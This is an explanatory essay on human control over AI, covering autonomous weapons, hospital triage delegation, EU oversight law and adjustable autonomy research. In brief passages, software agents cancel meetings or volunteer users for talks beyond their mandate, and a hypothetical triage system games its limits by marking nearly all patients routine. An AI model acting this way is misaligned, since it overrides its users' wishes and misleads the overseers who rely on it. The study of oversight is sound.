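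Requiring direct human control over each attack is a clear rule, but Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, calls it a ban in disguise. It would outlaw missile defences that have to fire faster than a person can approve, and few people object to those. It is also unclear what counts as one attack. A single launch can scatter many warheads over different targets, and in the law of war, "attack" often means a larger operation.

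Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, defends the more absolute position that giving machines authority over human life and death is wrong however advanced they become. Like Kant, Battaglia treats autonomy as the basis of moral obligation and human dignity, but the argument relies more on recent philosophers. It takes from Fischer and Ravizza the idea that responsible agents own the mechanism behind their actions, from Stephen Darwall the idea that moral obligations rest on demands people are entitled to make of each other, and from Robert Brandom the idea that responsible agents take part in giving and asking for reasons. On Battaglia's view, a machine can't recognise anybody's claim on it or take responsibility for what it does. A language model can produce a justification on request, but doing so would not commit it to anything.

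This position conflicts with the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that autonomous weapons might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, since they feel no fear or anger. Battaglia doesn't need to dispute that prediction, because the objection would stand even if the prediction came true. A later step in Battaglia's argument is weaker, because a machine's inability to bear responsibility doesn't show that whoever launches it has given it authority. Wood also denies that machines are agents, and concludes that what the weapon does is still the act of the human who launches it.

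Robert Sparrow, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, argues that even an enemy soldier is a person, and that respect for him requires somebody to decide whether he lives or dies. If the weapon selects him, nobody has made that decision. But the crew of a gun firing at a distant trench haven't considered the people in it individually either. So if Sparrow's argument is right, either much ordinary artillery fire is also wrong, or a decision about a place and a group of people can be enough.

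### Planning as a form of control

Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, argues that the debate focuses too much on what the weapon can do. The law of war requires that the effects of human decisions to attack be lawful, but no rule requires the weapon itself to distinguish civilians from combatants or to judge proportionality. People can do most of the work needed to meet that requirement before launch.

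In NATO's targeting procedure, political leaders approve broad sets of targets, such as ground forces or electric power. Military staff then work out which effects the commander wants, gather intelligence on particular targets and check that attacking them would be lawful. They compare the available weapons for each target and reject any that would cause excessive civilian harm. The unit that receives the mission plans it again in more detail, considering where civilians usually are, the time of day and the direction of attack. Roorda concludes that a state following similar steps could lawfully use autonomous weapons in many situations, provided that humans decide when and how to use them based on the conditions at the time.

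Control at the planning stage works best when the planners know what they are attacking. NATO calls the engagement of known, fully researched targets "deliberate targeting", and the engagement of targets that appear unexpectedly or need more research "dynamic targeting". In dynamic targeting, according to Roorda, staff must collect more information and someone with the proper authority must approve the engagement. A weapon that searched for such targets on its own would skip this step, unless someone had approved the whole class of targets in advance. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related criticism of the Dutch government's view that commanders exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. They argue that after launch, the state still owes civilians a duty of care but no longer has any means of acting on it.

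Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory supports Roorda only in part. A well-informed planner could satisfy the tracing condition, but the tracking condition depends on what the weapon would do if circumstances changed. In 2018 they doubted that autonomous weapons could follow the reasoning that international law requires or adjust to the many morally relevant features of a battlefield. Planners can compensate by choosing simple surroundings, such as open sea, but this works only while the surroundings stay simple.

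Wood thinks that requiring a machine to respond to moral reasons asks too much of a tool. Suppose he sets his office thermostat to 72°F, forgetting that a visiting colleague needs a warmer room because of a medical condition. The thermostat doesn't respond to this moral reason, yet Wood still controls it and is to blame for forgetting. On this view, control depends on whether a machine is "will-extending", meaning that it carries out what its user has decided to do.

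Control at a distance requires the user to understand the machine and its limits well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. The user must also know how to narrow the possible outcomes by limiting where and when it operates and what it may attack. The machine must not keep learning in the field, because it could then start to behave in ways the user does not understand. Wood also assumes throughout that users are trying in good faith to obey the law.

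Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A competent commander would keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are at home but tanks are still deployed. She could also make it attack only if several sensors agree, or load a list of markings it must never strike. If she sends it to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, each vehicle it hits is a result of her decision, even though she never saw it. The weapon might still hit a bulldozer, just as a grenade thrown into a building might kill a civilian nobody knew was there. Wood says she controls the weapon in both cases without fully controlling the outcome.

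That distinction is reasonable, but Wood applies it to an extreme case. He holds that somebody who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun but is using it with gross negligence. On this view, people can have meaningful control over a weapon and still use it very dangerously, so a law that required only such control would give civilians little protection. Wood in effect accepts this when he says that he isn't arguing for off-the-loop weapons, and that other legal and moral principles may forbid them.

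### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini reject the search for one rule that fits every weapon. They start from three jobs that a human has to do. One is to act as a fail-safe, catching errors that engineers' safeguards miss, such as a vision system mistaking a school bus for an ostrich. Another is to be somebody whom a court could hold criminally responsible. The human must also ensure that a moral agent, and not a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives. How closely a person must be involved in order to do all three depends on the weapon and its use. Slightly adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish five levels of control:

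1. A human selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets, and a human must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets under the supervision of a human who can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets on the basis of goals set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

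Levels 1 and 2 are the default. States could allow less human control only by international agreement, through rules that specify the weapon's purpose, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 might be acceptable for a system that only shoots down incoming missiles, since it doesn't aim at people and may have only seconds to react. Level 3 might be acceptable for planned attacks on known targets, where the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It might also be acceptable for weapons aimed at people in places without civilians, such as deserts or the high seas, because somebody could still check whether an enemy had been wounded or was surrendering. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in a swarm are harder to predict, which is a reason to use the stricter levels.

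Amoroso and Tamburrini consider level 5 incompatible with meaningful human control, except in the narrow case where an attack is so tightly limited in space and time that each targeting decision can be reliably traced to a person. Somebody who fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks has chosen the targets, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. But when a British Brimstone missile searches for targets inside a "kill box" drawn by its operator, they think the missile chooses the target. They call this a borderline case but would not make it an exception. They add that an earlier Brimstone, which could operate only in this way, did not meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a human pick the target by laser.

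Wood would presumably count a carefully planned Brimstone attack as under meaningful control. The disagreement is partly about how much a commander can know in advance. Amoroso and Tamburrini use a definition by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, on which a commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
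- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

To rely on this, she must be confident that the battlefield is similar to the one she has in mind. That confidence may be justified for a missile that arrives within a minute, but it is much harder to justify for a Harpy in its eighth hour, by which time the enemy may have moved a radar next to a hospital. Even if one accepts Wood's theory, the time between the last human decision and the attack matters, because the longer it is, the less able the user is to foresee the result.

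The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design, and allowing others under tight constraints. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer a stricter default that forbids whatever states haven't expressly permitted, since a list of prohibitions can miss a new weapon. One objection is that this default gives states that want such weapons a strong reason not to sign a treaty.

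### When the human decides but does little of the judging

All these proposals assume that a human who takes part in a decision contributes something to it. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts this for weapons that use AI, even when a person has to pull the trigger. Schwarz discusses ATLAS, a US Army programme meant to let ground vehicles find, identify and engage targets three times faster than crews could by hand, and Project Maven, which uses machine learning to pick out possible targets in drone footage. In both, a human makes the final decision, but the software determines much of what the human decides about.

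Speed is the most obvious problem. People can reason deliberately or quickly and automatically, and automatic reasoning tends to suppress doubt and ignore missing evidence. A system designed to shorten the time between detection and attack leaves people less time to deliberate, and a recommendation on a screen can itself make the decision feel urgent. Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated recommendations too much, makes the problem worse.

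An officer may also find it harder to judge a model's recommendation than a commander's order. She usually knows something about the commander's experience and prejudices, and can use this to decide whether to object to a doubtful order. She knows much less about how a model reached its recommendation or which people were missing from its training data. Long experience with one system might help, but developers keep updating the software, so what she learned may no longer apply. Schwarz concludes that the conditions for moral responsibility "cannot be ensured" with such weapons, but still values meaningful human control as a legal minimum.

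Schwarz argues mainly from philosophy, psychology and the stated aims of military programmes. The argument gives good reasons to expect shallow approvals, but includes no data on how often weapons crews defer or whether more time would change their decisions. A slower system with a well-trained operator could avoid some of these problems, but would lose some of the speed that armies want to buy.

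Wood agrees with much of this, although Schwarz would reject his view of machines as tools. He calls a system "will-offloading" if it leads people to defer to it instead of judging for themselves, and his main example is software that recommends targets. Somebody launching an autonomous weapon has to think through the engagement beforehand, while a person who receives recommendations may start thinking only after the software has framed the decision. Wood therefore concludes that a commander who launches a weapon that cannot be recalled can have more control than an officer who approves every strike.

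This comparison is somewhat unfair, because it sets a careful commander against a careless officer. The officer might study each recommendation and reject many, as Wood allows when he says that design and training make a difference. And the commander might accept the map square and target list that planning software proposed. Armies now use AI for planning too, so moving control to that stage doesn't necessarily avoid Schwarz's objection. The stage at which a person judges seems less important than whether they have the time and knowledge to judge and actually do so, though a rule requiring approval can guarantee only that they had the opportunity.

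### The school in Minab

A 2026 strike in Iran shows how difficult it can be to tell whether anybody used that opportunity. It hit an elementary school in Minab, beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report.

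Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so none of these explanations is officially confirmed.

It is also not publicly known whether an AI system proposed the school as a target, what the people who approved the strike could see, or whether a more careful check would have stopped them. The three alleged causes would have different implications. If the records still showed a military building, a conscientious officer who relied on them might have approved the strike too, in which case requiring human approval would not have helped. If somebody ignored a warning, people had the relevant information and failed to use it. Only over-reliance on the software would directly support Schwarz's argument, though all three causes may have contributed.

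If humans did approve the target, the case also falls largely outside the debate about autonomous weapons, because the usual definition doesn't cover software that only recommends targets. A treaty on autonomous weapons might therefore not regulate such software.

### Where the rules stand

No such treaty exists yet. States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its review conference ran in Geneva from 16 November 2026 until early on 21 November. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it would be legally binding, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Campaigners wanted the conference to start a one-year negotiation on a binding protocol, according to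 Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, as InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports. The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and pointed out that the month before, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported negotiations. Meanwhile, the ordinary law of war applies to these weapons, as it does to any other.

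Wood notes that by 2025 the experts in the diplomatic talks had replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older phrase too political. The new phrase fits a graded model of control better than it fits a demand that a human approve every attack, but it leaves open what should happen when states disagree about the context.

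The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as quoted by Wood, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon readily, see its status, and use clear procedures to switch its functions on and off. This wording doesn't require a human to approve each attack. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, says people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means.

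The 2023 wording may no longer be in force. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. A separate targeting doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish, anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor them. According to NDTV, the doctrine states that the speed of future war may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Amoroso and Tamburrini warned in 2021 against relying on such national policies, because the directive then in force let senior officials set aside its limits.

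## What must hold before a decision is handed to an AI?

A commander who launches a weapon she can't recall has to settle everything beforehand. Most civilian handovers can be reconsidered later, but people don't always do so, and the loan officer drifted into handing over her decisions without noticing. So the conditions at the time of the handover matter a good deal.

Suppose family doctors send a large hospital 300 referral letters a day. Consultants read them and mark each patient urgent, soon or routine, or send the letter back with advice. The hospital wants an AI system to do this sorting, known as triage, by itself. Triage does not decide treatment, but a patient wrongly marked routine could wait months with a failing heart valve.

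Writers on aviation, automated cars, human oversight and software agents have proposed conditions for handing a decision to a machine. They had different worries, but their proposals are fairly compatible.

### Checking a system before relying on it

Airliners carry collision avoidance systems, which coordinate with nearby aircraft and get the plane out of danger very quickly. The normal policy is for pilots to defer to the system in a split-second emergency, but they can override it and sometimes should, for example when the other plane's pilot is plainly overriding that plane's system.

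If a pilot sees that he ought to override the system to avoid a collision, but the cockpit controls don't allow it, it would be unfair to blame him for not overriding it. But van den Hoven has argued, in earlier work that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on, that the pilot may be to blame for an earlier omission. Pilots have a duty to check their working environment before they enter it, or to have somebody inspect it for them, to establish whether they will be able to do what they ought to do there. If the pilot could have checked and didn't, his responsibility for the collision traces back to that failure, much as a drunk driver's traces back to his drinking. Van den Hoven calls the duty to make sure that one can carry out one's other duties a "meta-task responsibility".

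No pilot can inspect a whole aircraft, so pilots have to trust engineers, mechanics, inspectors and administrative staff. If one of them has done poor work, responsibility may lie with that person rather than the pilot. Because pilots have a duty to check the aircraft, designers also have a duty to build the system so that its users can check it without undue difficulty.

At the hospital, the consultant in charge of triage should ask whether she would notice the kind of letter the system tends to miss, and whether she could still move the patient up the queue in time. She could find out a lot by running the system on last year's letters. A supplier that forbids such a trial, say to protect its trade secrets, fails in the designer's duty and gives the hospital a good reason not to buy. The duty to check is harder to apply to a junior doctor who arrives after the system is in place. She can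 check it too, but if she doesn't like what she finds, she can only complain or look for another job, so the duty seems to fall mainly on whoever decides to install the system. They also have to repeat the check after every software update.

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

A more general account of what to check for comes from engineers who design cars and aircraft that share the controls with a person. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, relate control to several other things that people often run together with it. The central four are these:

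- *Control* is having enough influence on a situation to make it develop, or stay, the way one prefers.
- *Ability* is having the means to perceive what is happening, choose a suitable action and perform it. It includes resources such as time and staff as well as skill.
- *Authority* is what somebody may do. It covers both permission to exercise control and permission to change who exercises it.
- *Responsibility* is a duty that somebody has beforehand, and for which others can hold them to account afterwards.

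To control an AI, people need the ability and the authority to do so, and a sense of responsibility gives them a motive. Even then they may not act on it. For example, a consultant with the skill, time and right to correct the triage list may still leave it unchanged.

The model's main rule, which also appears in Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' design properties, is that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. The rule applies to both the machine's authority and the human's, and the effects of breaking it depend on which limit is exceeded.

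If authority exceeds ability, a person or system may make bad decisions with the hospital's full approval. The hospital might let the system sort letters about children when its developers trained it only on letters about adults. Or it might let a consultant overrule any result but give her only ten seconds for each letter.

It is unfair to give someone more responsibility than authority. A triage manager who signs the daily list but can't change it will get the blame for its mistakes. Flemisch and colleagues cite the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, who calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the human absorbs the blame for a failure she could not control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. In the extreme case, a machine does the whole task while the human keeps all the responsibility.

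A person's ability can also exceed their authority, which is more wasteful than dangerous. A clinic secretary may notice that a patient has had three referral letters in a month, each expressing more concern than the last, but have no authority to move him up the waiting list.

Engineers sometimes break the rule on purpose. One prototype of a highly automated car could take over in an emergency that developed too fast for a human to react. Its designers still let the driver override it then, when the driver's ability was lowest, because the law required that drivers always have the last word. That choice is defensible, so the rule is a strong presumption rather than a law of good design, and anyone who wants an exception should have to explain its purpose.

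The model also provides no common scale for a consultant's ability and her responsibility. A hospital could use it to spot a gross mismatch, such as the ten seconds per letter, but not to work out whether one minute would be enough.

### What the person who oversees the system needs

Most organisations that hand over a decision to an AI keep someone to oversee the AI. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer can reliably do this if and only if they meet four conditions.

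The overseer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. She lacks this if the stop button is broken or if nobody reads the objections she files. She needs *epistemic access*, which means knowing enough about the situation to see a risk coming and what would avert it, though she doesn't have to understand everything about the system. She needs *self-control*, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Lack of sleep can take this away, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. She also needs *fitting intentions*, because she won't reduce the risk if she doesn't want to.

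According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for how well the risk is managed. An effective overseer is therefore someone who is responsible in this sense and also means well. For example, a consultant who lets the system's errors through in the hope that the hospital will scrap it is fully responsible for what happens to the patients, but she does not protect them.

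The conditions come from an argument about what it takes to avert a risk, not from an experiment. Sterz and colleagues leave terms such as "sufficient knowledge" vague on purpose, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different kinds of knowledge. How much knowledge is enough in a given setting remains open.

Still, the conditions help to predict where oversight will go wrong. Someone who oversees the triage system and must also meet a waiting-time target has conflicting duties, because moving one patient up can push others past the target. Having to account for her decisions may make her pay closer attention, but if she must write a report only when she overrules the system, she may let doubtful results stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and on research into job design, adds that designers can't prevent ill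 intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work satisfying. All this is much easier to arrange before the system starts than after the hospital has assigned the consultants' time to other work.

### Six conditions, applied to the hospital

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind propose rules for a newer kind of handover, in which people delegate tasks to AI agents and the agents delegate parts of those tasks to other agents or to people. They argue that delegation passes on authority and responsibility as well as work, and that it requires some ground for trust.

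Together with the earlier accounts, their proposals suggest that a handover is legitimate if:

1. the person who makes it has the authority to give the decision away;
2. they know what the system can and cannot do;
3. they choose freely;
4. they limit what they hand over;
5. they can take it back in practice; and
6. a named human can still answer for the results.

It is easiest to see what each condition protects by supposing that the hospital meets all the others.

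**Authority.** Within authority, the engineers' model distinguishes the right to do a task from the right to decide who does it. A consultant who connects her department's inbox to an AI system without asking anyone has the right to sort the letters, but the hospital has the right to decide who sorts them. Even if the AI sorts them very well, the hospital and her colleagues have lost their say, and nobody but her has considered the patients' interests. Tomašev and colleagues apply a similar principle to software. An agent that delegates part of its task may pass on only the permissions that part requires, and it may need a third party's approval to pass on any.

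**Knowledge.** The hospital believes that the system uses the whole letter, but it doesn't process attached test results. Because the hospital doesn't know what risk it has accepted, it can't warn anyone or compensate by having a person read the attachments. Both the tracing condition and Sterz and colleagues' demand for epistemic access support the requirement for knowledge. Tomašev and colleagues say that trust in a system should match what it can do. They note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are wrong, so the hospital can't rely on the system's own confidence estimates.

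**Free choice.** This condition has the least support. Sterz and colleagues require that an overseer be free in her actions, and Fischer and Ravizza exclude decisions that somebody else has planted, but neither account was written about an institution under pressure. Suppose the health ministry threatens to close the department unless it adopts the system within a month. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a well-known case in which a captain tells a man called Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will be. They cite the philosopher Frances Kamm's view that the captain is responsible, not Jim, because the captain set up the choice. The ministry would likewise bear most of the responsibility for a bad triage system. The patients would also lose a safeguard, because the hospital's agreement would no longer show that anybody there thought the system suitable. But ordinary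 pressure can't be enough to make a choice unfree, because nearly every hospital has long queues and a tight budget, and hardly any handover would then be legitimate.

**Limits.** *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives the example of a woman who lets a software agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then expires automatically, and she can revoke it sooner if the agent misbehaves. The hospital could similarly let the system sort only letters about adults, for six months, with no power to refuse a referral. Tomašev and colleagues would set tighter limits where an action is hard to undo, and they count even sending an email outside the organisation as irreversible. If the hospital sets no limits, the supplier may add a feature that sends unconvincing letters back to the family doctor, and the system would then be refusing patients without anyone at the hospital having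 agreed to it.

Limiting what an AI system may do doesn't determine how it will act within those limits. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes the authority users transfer to an agent from whether the agent uses it as they expect. A system that sorts people into urgent and routine cases could stay within its permissions and still keep the urgent list short by marking nearly everyone routine.

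**Revocation.** The hospital must be able to take the decision back from the system. Sorting 300 letters a day at four minutes each takes 20 hours of consultants' time. In the first month, the hospital could switch the system off and return to the old arrangement. Two years later, it has filled those hours with clinics and has not replaced two consultants who retired, and some of the younger doctors have never sorted referrals. If somebody then discovers that the system often misses one kind of heart failure, the hospital would struggle to switch it off.

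The off switch still works, but if the hospital uses it, 1,500 unread letters will pile up in a working week, with urgent cases scattered among them. The manager may conclude, perhaps correctly, that a faulty system is safer than none. The hospital still has the formal power to revoke the handover, but it has lost the practical power without anyone deciding to give it up.

It isn't obvious that Sterz and colleagues' definition of causal power covers this case. They distinguish options that only *seem* to make a difference from those that are real but unattractive, such as stopping a whole production line. The hospital's switch looks like a real but unattractive option. But causal power matters because it lets someone reduce a risk, and an action that would harm more patients than it saves doesn't reduce it. It seems better to say that the hospital has power over the system but no longer over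 the risk.

Flemisch and colleagues warn that closer cooperation between humans and machines increases the risk of dependency. Tomašev and colleagues want users to keep the right to withdraw at any time, but "subject to agreement terms or exit penalties", and a large enough penalty would make the right worthless. A contract can limit penalties, but to keep the handover revocable the hospital would also have to go on employing enough consultants to sort referrals, and perhaps run a day each month without the system to check that they can manage. That would use up part of the savings that made the system attractive, so organisations will probably be tempted to skip it.

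**An answerable human.** If the hospital named a "clinical lead for AI triage" but gave her no power over the system, it would only put her in the crumple zone. Responsibility can also get lost among several machines. The triage system might use one agent to translate letters and another to summarise them, each from a different company. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks" for such chains. At certain points, an agent must either assume full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human at the top for fresh authority. An agent has no money and can't feel bound by a promise, so in practice a company would have to accept the liability. Even then, a patient who waited four months for an urgent appointment may get a payment from an insurer and still find nobody who can explain the delay or who feels obliged to prevent the next one.

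A hospital could meet all six conditions and still make a poor decision, such as choosing a system that sorts letters worse than its consultants do. The conditions concern whether the hospital had the right to make the decision and whether it can correct a mistake.

### What law and official guidance demand

The European Union's AI Act sets some of these conditions for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate to the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system in a safe state. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,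 training, authority and support.

These provisions match the conditions on knowledge and revocation quite well, and they partly meet the condition that a human be answerable. But Sterz and colleagues find the list in Article 14 uneven. It combines concrete items, such as a stop button, with open-ended ones, such as understanding a system's limits, and it names only automation bias among the many psychological effects that can weaken oversight. It also mentions the system's output but not its input, so an overseer could satisfy it without knowing that the triage system never reads the attachments. It requires a way to stop the system, but it doesn't require that the hospital be able to cope afterwards. EU law does require something similar of banks, which must have an exit strategy for outside computer services that support their critical functions.

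None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products such as machines. Which date applies to a hospital depends on how the law classifies its software. The Act lists the triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use, but it is not obvious that this covers sorting routine referrals.

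Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people, including patients, the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that a law authorises or to which the person explicitly consents. Stricter rules apply if the decision uses health data. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

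Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, an organisation might hope to escape it by having somebody click on every result, as the bank did with the loan officer. European regulators have said that token human involvement doesn't count, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By the same reasoning, a triage category that consultants almost never change might count as a decision too. Article 22 does little for the other conditions. It lets a patient challenge an individual result, but it doesn't require the hospital to know the system's limits or to be able to stop using it.

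The voluntary framework for AI agents that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026 comes closest to the condition on limits. It advises organisations to assess and bound the risks before they deploy an agent, for example by restricting the tools and data it can reach, and to decide when a human must approve an action. It also asks them to make humans meaningfully accountable. A hospital that followed the framework would have to consider the scope of the handover in advance, which Article 22 of the GDPR does not require.

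### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

Ben Green, a legal scholar and computer scientist, examined 41 policy documents from around the world that call for human oversight of algorithms, and he thinks rules of this kind can do harm. As Sterz and colleagues report, his criticism starts from evidence that people are often bad at overseeing algorithms. They accept wrong results and overrule right ones, and there is little proof that a human and a machine together reliably decide better than either alone. If people oversee badly, a rule that requires oversight fails to protect anybody. Worse, it makes a flawed system look acceptable, because officials can point to the human overseeing it.

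It would be odd for the hospital to buy the system because it expects better or faster triage than its consultants can provide, and then appoint a consultant to catch the system's mistakes. Once the board has heard that a consultant oversees every result, it may stop asking whether the system is good enough to use. If a patient is harmed, the consultant is the obvious person to blame.

Green proposes instead that before an institution deploys a system, it should have to produce evidence that people can actually oversee the system.

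Sterz and colleagues reply that this is no reason to dismiss human oversight. The evidence is mixed. In some studies people did catch a machine's errors, and it can help to train them on examples of the system failing or to have them form their own view of a case before they see its result, though these measures don't work consistently. More importantly, they argue that a rule demanding only a human's presence invites the abuse Green describes. The rule should instead demand that the human have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A system that nobody can oversee would then break the rule, and the presence of a human couldn't be used to excuse it.

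This is a good reply, but it works only if somebody tests whether the conditions hold. Nearly any hospital could claim that its overseer has sufficient knowledge. It would learn more by slipping fifty wrongly sorted letters into her normal work and counting how many she corrects. If she finds eight, the hospital should not tell its patients that a doctor is checking the results. It could change her job and test again, or give up the system. If it has good evidence that the system makes fewer serious mistakes than the consultants did, it might instead decide to run the system without a human check on each letter. It should then say so openly, and a board member should answer for the decision.

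## When should a machine hand a decision back to a human?

A rule for handing decisions back to a human has to cover what happens when nobody answers. A hospital that lets a system sort referral letters by itself will still want some letters to go to a consultant, such as those describing a condition the system has rarely encountered. But the consultant may be in a clinic all afternoon. If the system waits for her, the patient waits too, and if it goes ahead without her, handing the decision back achieved nothing.

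Computer scientists call this problem adjustable autonomy. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe developed a general model of it in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2002), after their own software office assistant made some embarrassing mistakes.

### An assistant that waited too long, then not long enough

Electric Elves was a team of software agents at the University of Southern California. Each member of a research group had an agent, called Friday, that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. Most often, Friday had to decide whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday, but might take an hour to answer a message while colleagues waited in the meeting room.

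The first version of Friday learned from its user's past answers when to act and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues gathered for meetings and heard nothing. The developers then had Friday act alone if it got no answer within five minutes. That worked better at first, but in daily use one Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting after the time limit ran out and it chose wrongly. Another volunteered Tambe for a talk he didn't want to give and cancelled his meeting with the division director. A third delayed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

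Both versions relied on a single, rigid transfer. One unread message could hold up everybody when there was no time limit. A fixed limit gave the decision to the machine after five minutes, even when a mistake would be serious and the machine had little basis for choosing.

Scerri and colleagues replaced the single transfer with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a sequence planned in advance that can pass control back and forth and change the deadline. They write H(5)A for a strategy that gives the human five minutes and then lets the agent decide. In a longer strategy, the agent might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to allow more time for a reply, and act only if there is still no answer. The agent has to plan the whole sequence because the value of asking depends on what it can do if no answer comes. If it can take the decision back, it can reasonably ask someone who has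 excellent judgment but is often unavailable.

### How long to wait

In the simplest strategy, the machine asks a human and acts alone if no answer comes by time T. Its expected value is

Expected value = ∫₀ᵀ p(t)[Q_H − W(t)]dt + P(no answer by T)[Q_A − W(T)]

Here p(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the quality of the human's and the machine's decisions, and W is the loss from waiting. The integral covers cases where the human answers in time, and the other term covers cases where the machine has to decide after everyone has waited until T.

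Suppose that the human's decision is worth 10 points and the machine's is worth 6. The human's answers arrive at a rate of 0.1 a minute, so the average wait is 10 minutes. Waiting t minutes subtracts 0.02t² points, which is 2 points after 10 minutes and 8 after 20. If the machine acts at once, the result is worth 6 points. If it waits for as long as the human takes, the average is also 6, because the points lost to occasional very long waits cancel out the benefit of the better decision. The machine does best if it waits up to 10 minutes and then decides itself, which gives an average of about 7.47 points.

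The best limit is ten minutes because that is when the penalty for waiting another minute matches the expected benefit. Each further minute brings roughly a one-in-ten chance of a decision that is 4 points better, so it is worth about 0.4 points. The penalty for each further minute keeps rising and reaches 0.4 points at minute ten. If the penalty were the same every minute, it would never cross the benefit, and the machine should either wait indefinitely or not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues prove a more general version of this result and conclude that no single strategy is best everywhere.

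Postponing can help too. If the machine has no answer after ten minutes, it can move the meeting back by ten, which in effect restarts the wait. This is better than acting alone as long as the postponement inconveniences the other people by less than about 1.47 points. But if every postponement inconveniences them equally, the same calculation recommends another one at minute 20 and another at minute 30. Something similar must have gone wrong with the meeting that Friday delayed almost 50 times. The later version counted the inconvenience of each delay to the other people and in effect ruled out a fourth delay.

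### How the revised system performed

The revised Friday chose its strategy with a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, estimates how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another, and works out the best action in each. A single meeting had 2,800 possible situations. These were defined partly by the user's location, because people answered in about five minutes at their desks but took about an hour on a handheld device.

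Scerri and colleagues calculated the value of three ways a machine could handle a decision about a meeting. For a small meeting with the user in the office, acting at once had a value of 14.8, asking the user and waiting indefinitely had a value of −277, and asking but then taking the decision back had a value of 41.9. But for a large meeting in which an absent user had only a passive part, asking first was worth no more than acting at once.

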